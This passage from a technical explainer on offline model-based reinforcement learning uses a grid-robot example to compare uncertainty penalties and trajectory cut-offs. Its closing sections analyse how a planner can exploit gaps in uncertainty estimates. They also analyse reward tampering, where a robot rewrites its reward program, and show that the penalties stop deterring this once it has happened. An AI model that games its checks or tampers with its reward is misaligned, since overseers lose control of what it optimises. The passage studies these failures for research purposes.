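where u is an estimate of the model's error for this state and action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough to cover the most value that an error could add. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return in the model is then never higher than the real return.

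For the grid robot, let u be the share of probability that the model may be putting on the wrong next square. The log contains no push against the wall, so u = 1 for that push. For simplicity, let u = 0 everywhere else. The robot can earn at most 1 per run, and no sooner than one step after the push, so λ = 0.9 is enough. The penalty applies to the second move of the straight route, so that route now scores 0.73 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.08, and the robot takes the doorway instead.

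If the wall had a gap in the robot's row that the operator never used, the log and the scores would be the same as before.

| Route | Score without penalty | Score with penalty | Real return, solid wall | Real return, gap in the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.73 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Round by the doorway | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The penalty stops the robot from taking the false shortcut in the first room, but it also stops it from taking a good route in the second. Lowering λ doesn't solve this, because any value below 0.38 sends the robot straight ahead in both rooms. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the log.

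In practice, nobody has an estimate with the required guarantee. In the experiments, each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. Yu and colleagues set λ by hand and advise a larger value if u understates the true error.

The penalty improved MBPO's score on eleven of twelve logs of simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On the other, a hopper log that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. Imitating that log scored 111.9, so the data contained good behaviour that the penalised agent mostly missed. However, the unpenalised scores on this log varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34.5.

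A penalised agent can still learn behaviour that isn't in its log. In another test, the log came from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. The penalised agent's return was 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best logged run and 14 for an agent trained without the penalty. The penalised agent could learn movements that weren't in the log because the model's estimated error stayed low for some of them.

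### Ending the trajectory

*MOReL* (2020) uses a harsher rule:

```
if the networks disagree about (state, action) by more than a threshold:
    next state = HALT, reward = -κ      # the agent can never leave HALT
else:
    use the model's prediction
```

Measuring disagreement is simple. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the difference between the networks' predictions for the same state and action.

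Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. If u were 0.3 at the gap in the wall, the straight route would score 0.49 under MOPO, and the robot would take it. MOReL with a low threshold would end the trajectory at the gap. If the wall were solid and u were still 0.3, the robot under MOPO would still take the straight route and hit the wall.

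Both ideas remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots with a penalty like MOPO's. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends trajectories as MOReL does, but without the negative reward. Ending a trajectory this way deters an agent only if continuing would bring it positive reward. In a task where every step gives a reward of −1, the agent would have an incentive to end the trajectory early.

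### Growing error with low uncertainty

These methods assume that uncertainty rises when the model goes wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this assumption can fail over long trajectories in Dreamer-type models. They trained agents on four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task, and fitted an ensemble of five networks to predict the next hidden state. They then let the agents imagine 50 steps, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

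The position error grew steadily from familiar starting points, while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. Disagreement was high at first from unfamiliar starting points but soon fell to the same level, although the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined trajectories drift towards familiar hidden states. The networks' predictions for each next step agree there, even though the trajectory as a whole no longer matches reality. By contrast, when models work with joint angles and speeds instead of images, their predictions usually become unstable and their uncertainty rises too.

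The grid robot shows how this can happen. Its model predicts, with high uncertainty, that one step will take it through the wall. The squares on the far side are all familiar, so the model's uncertainty is low for every later step, even though the real robot is still stuck at the wall.

The imagined rewards were also too high on average, probably because the familiar states came from a trained agent that performed well. This matters for Dreamer because its policy learns from imagined rewards. The evidence for the attractor is mostly visual, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation. Their trajectories were also about three times as long as those DreamerV3 trains on.

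### Carrying doubt along the trajectory

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a Lucid World Model, which multiplies its confidence from step to step so that one doubtful step affects everything after it. It works with models like DreamerV3, whose hidden state consists of many choices among a fixed set of options. DreamerV3 predicts a probability for each option and mixes in a fixed 1% of pure chance. The Lucid World Model lets that share vary. It converts the predictor's raw outputs into non-negative amounts of evidence, adds them up to a total S, and computes the doubt

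u = W/(W + S)

W is a constant, usually 2. Evidence worth eight observations gives a doubt of 0.2, and no evidence gives 1.

The raw outputs alone wouldn't measure experience, because the same confident prediction can come with a lot of evidence or a little. Wen and colleagues add a training term that pulls all evidence towards zero, while fitting the log keeps evidence high only for steps the agent has really taken. In a lookup table, S could count how often the agent had tried an action in a state. A neural network shares its weights between states, so support for the link between doubt and experience has to come from experiments.

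The trust in a step is τ = (1 − u)/0.99, and the trust in a trajectory is the product of these factors. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 each reduce it to 0.37, and later steps can't restore it. For training, the Lucid World Model changes Dreamer's λ-return to

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λτ)V(s′) + λτR_(t+1)]

where λ is Dreamer's setting of 0.95, not MOPO's penalty weight. A doubtful step passes on less of the imagined return and relies more on the critic.

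Suppose the robot is on a square beside the wall, its critic assigns 0 to every position, and the move into the wall has a doubt of 0.8. The target for that square falls from 0.73 to 0.15. But if the critic wrongly assigns 1 to the position inside the wall, the target rises from 0.78 to 0.87, because the doubt gives more weight to the critic's mistaken value. In Wen and colleagues' own analysis, reducing trust tightens the error bound only if the model's later errors are large compared with the critic's.

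To choose actions, they instead multiply each imagined reward by the trust accumulated so far, and count the untrusted share as zero. The straight route then scores 0.15, which is less than the doorway route. This method is cautious only when rewards are positive. If every move has a reward of −1, a first step with low trust shrinks all the later penalties and makes the plan look better.

The doubt signal did well in detection tests. A simulated cheetah fell 20 times in a row, and its alarm went off before every fall, a median of four steps ahead. The entropy of the same predictions, a common measure of uncertainty, flagged none of the falls. When the researchers opened a sealed room in a maze, doubt separated the new views from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96 across four kinds of world model. Many of the other signals did worse than chance because the new room had familiar walls,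 which produced confident predictions.

There is less evidence that acting on uncertainty helps. In one maze, the researchers repainted the far half of a dead end. In a single pair of runs, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the same agent without this rule. The walls had not moved, so turning back saved time only because the goal was elsewhere. If the goal had been in the repainted part, the rule would have steered the agent away from it, as MOPO's penalty steers the robot away from the gap.

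A broader test used Crafter, a survival game, where the agent chose among eight imagined futures at every step. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, weighting rewards by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps. An agent trained with the new return also learned the game faster than ordinary DreamerV3. Wen and colleagues do not compare imagined with real returns, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from reduced exploitation.

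Accumulated trust partly measures the length of the trajectory. Discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps reduced the remaining error about as much as discarding the deepest fifth. Among steps of equal depth, filtering by trust still removed 11% of the error on average.

### Limits for a robot's model

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, offer a framework for robots that uses two limits. An imagined trajectory ends if

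- the uncertainty of a single step reaches κ₁, or
- the sum of the uncertainties so far exceeds κ₂.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposes the first limit, which resembles MOReL's rule without the penalty. The second limit stops a trajectory once it has accumulated many small errors. Together they allow long trajectories where the model is accurate and cut them short elsewhere, so the designer doesn't have to pick one length for the whole task.

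The framework also changes how an ensemble makes predictions. Suppose two networks predict that a robot will roll 9 cm and 11 cm, each with a variance of 1. Picking one at random gives a total variance of 2, which exaggerates how unpredictable the robot is. A method called Infoprop treats the two predictions as noisy measurements of one true prediction. It combines them into a mean of 10 cm and a variance of 1, and counts their disagreement towards the second limit instead of adding it to the variance.

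With this method, a small self-balancing robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving. It clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. The robot added new data after each round, so the area where the model was reliable grew.

Infoprop assumes that the networks are right on average wherever they agree. If they share a bias, it combines their predictions into a confident wrong answer. The results also come from robots whose state is a short list of physical measurements. Frauenknecht and colleagues leave models that learn from images to future work, and cite *Biased Dreams* as a reason to expect differences. When uncertainty stays low while the error grows, as it did in *Biased Dreams*, the sum in the second limit is little more than a count of steps.

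### Repairing the model with human judgement

The other methods keep an agent away from doubtful predictions, including correct ones. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct the predictions instead, without new recordings. A person sees two short imagined trajectories and picks the more realistic one. The model should then predict this choice with probability

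P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two trajectories. This is the formula that Kazantzidis and colleagues used to learn a reward model for driving, but here the labels train the dynamics.

The person comparing trajectories has to judge which is more realistic. If asked which is better at reaching the pad, they might pick the one that goes through the wall because it is faster, and the label would reinforce the error.

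Suppose the robot's model gives a probability of 0.99 to entering the wall and 0.01 to staying put. The formula then gives a 1% chance that the person picks staying put. When the person does pick it, training raises its probability relative to entering the wall. But because the label compares only these two outcomes, the model could fit it while giving most of the probability to a third, such as slipping backwards. A recorded collision would show directly what happens.

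This helps explain why learning from scratch took about a million labels to match 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. RENEW chooses starting points where an ensemble disagrees, so that few labels go to steps the model already predicts well. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2% with RENEW, and to 93.2% with random starting points. In the puzzle game Sokoban, random starting points made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

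However, the labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people. Human labels would contain mistakes, and small errors in a robot's grip may be hard to see. The paper also measures prediction errors and uncertainty but does not test whether an agent exploits the repaired model. A maze model that is right 97.2% of the time still contains errors, and a planner may be able to exploit even one of them.

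RENEW also has the weakness of ensembles. If all the networks predict that the path through the wall is clear, RENEW will seldom query a person about that path.

### The uncertainty estimate as a target

A planner that maximises r − λu can gain by finding plans whose reward r is overestimated or whose uncertainty u is underestimated. Both errors raise a plan's score, so the optimiser's curse applies to both.

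Suppose an estimate flags 99% of all false shortcuts and misses the rest at random. If the model contains 100 false shortcuts, there is a 63% chance that at least one escapes, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. If a missed shortcut scores higher than every plan that uses no false shortcut, the planner chooses it. A test on ordinary data would still show the estimate to be 99% reliable. MOPO's guarantee avoids this problem by requiring u to be at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, but no practical estimate is known to meet that condition.

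*Biased Dreams* suggests that such openings can arise without a search for them. In those models, imagined trajectories drifted by themselves towards states with low disagreement and high predicted reward. Berger and colleagues did not train their policies against the uncertainty estimate, so their results show that it can fail where reward is overestimated, but not that an agent learned to exploit it. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem, because it comes from how the model represents states.

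Using several estimates helps only if their errors differ, and estimates learned from the same log may be wrong in the same places. New real data is a more independent check, because the result of a failed plan can be used to correct both the estimate and the model. An agent limited to a fixed log never gets new data.

### Correctly predicted tampering

All these methods target differences between the model and reality, but the model may be accurate about what happens when the robot rewrites its reward program. The members of an ensemble that has learned what the new code does will agree about it, and a short trajectory that starts near the computer will include the higher reward. A person asked whether it is realistic that different code gives more reward would correctly say yes, so RENEW would make the model more certain of it. Yu and colleagues note that MOPO finds the optimal policy when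 the model is perfect and the error estimate u is 0 everywhere. That policy is optimal for the reward the agent receives, so here it includes tampering.

A penalty for uncertainty can discourage the robot from rewriting the program for the first time. Suppose its model correctly predicts a return of 7.29 from the rewrite, but nobody has tried it, so u is still 1 for that move. The new program would give a reward of 1 on every move forever, so an error could add as much as 10 in value, and λ has to rise to 9. The rewrite happens on the third move, so the discounted penalty is 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. The plan therefore scores 0, and the robot goes round by the doorway, which scores 0.39.

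Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also avoids tampering that has never happened, but because it keeps a hypothesis in which tampering is fatal. MOPO's penalty depends only on the model's uncertainty about the outcome. If the robot rewrites the program once by accident, the counting rule behind the Lucid World Model reduces that uncertainty from 1 to 2/3. The plan to rewrite the program then scores 2.43, more than six times the doorway's score, and each further rewrite in the log raises its score.
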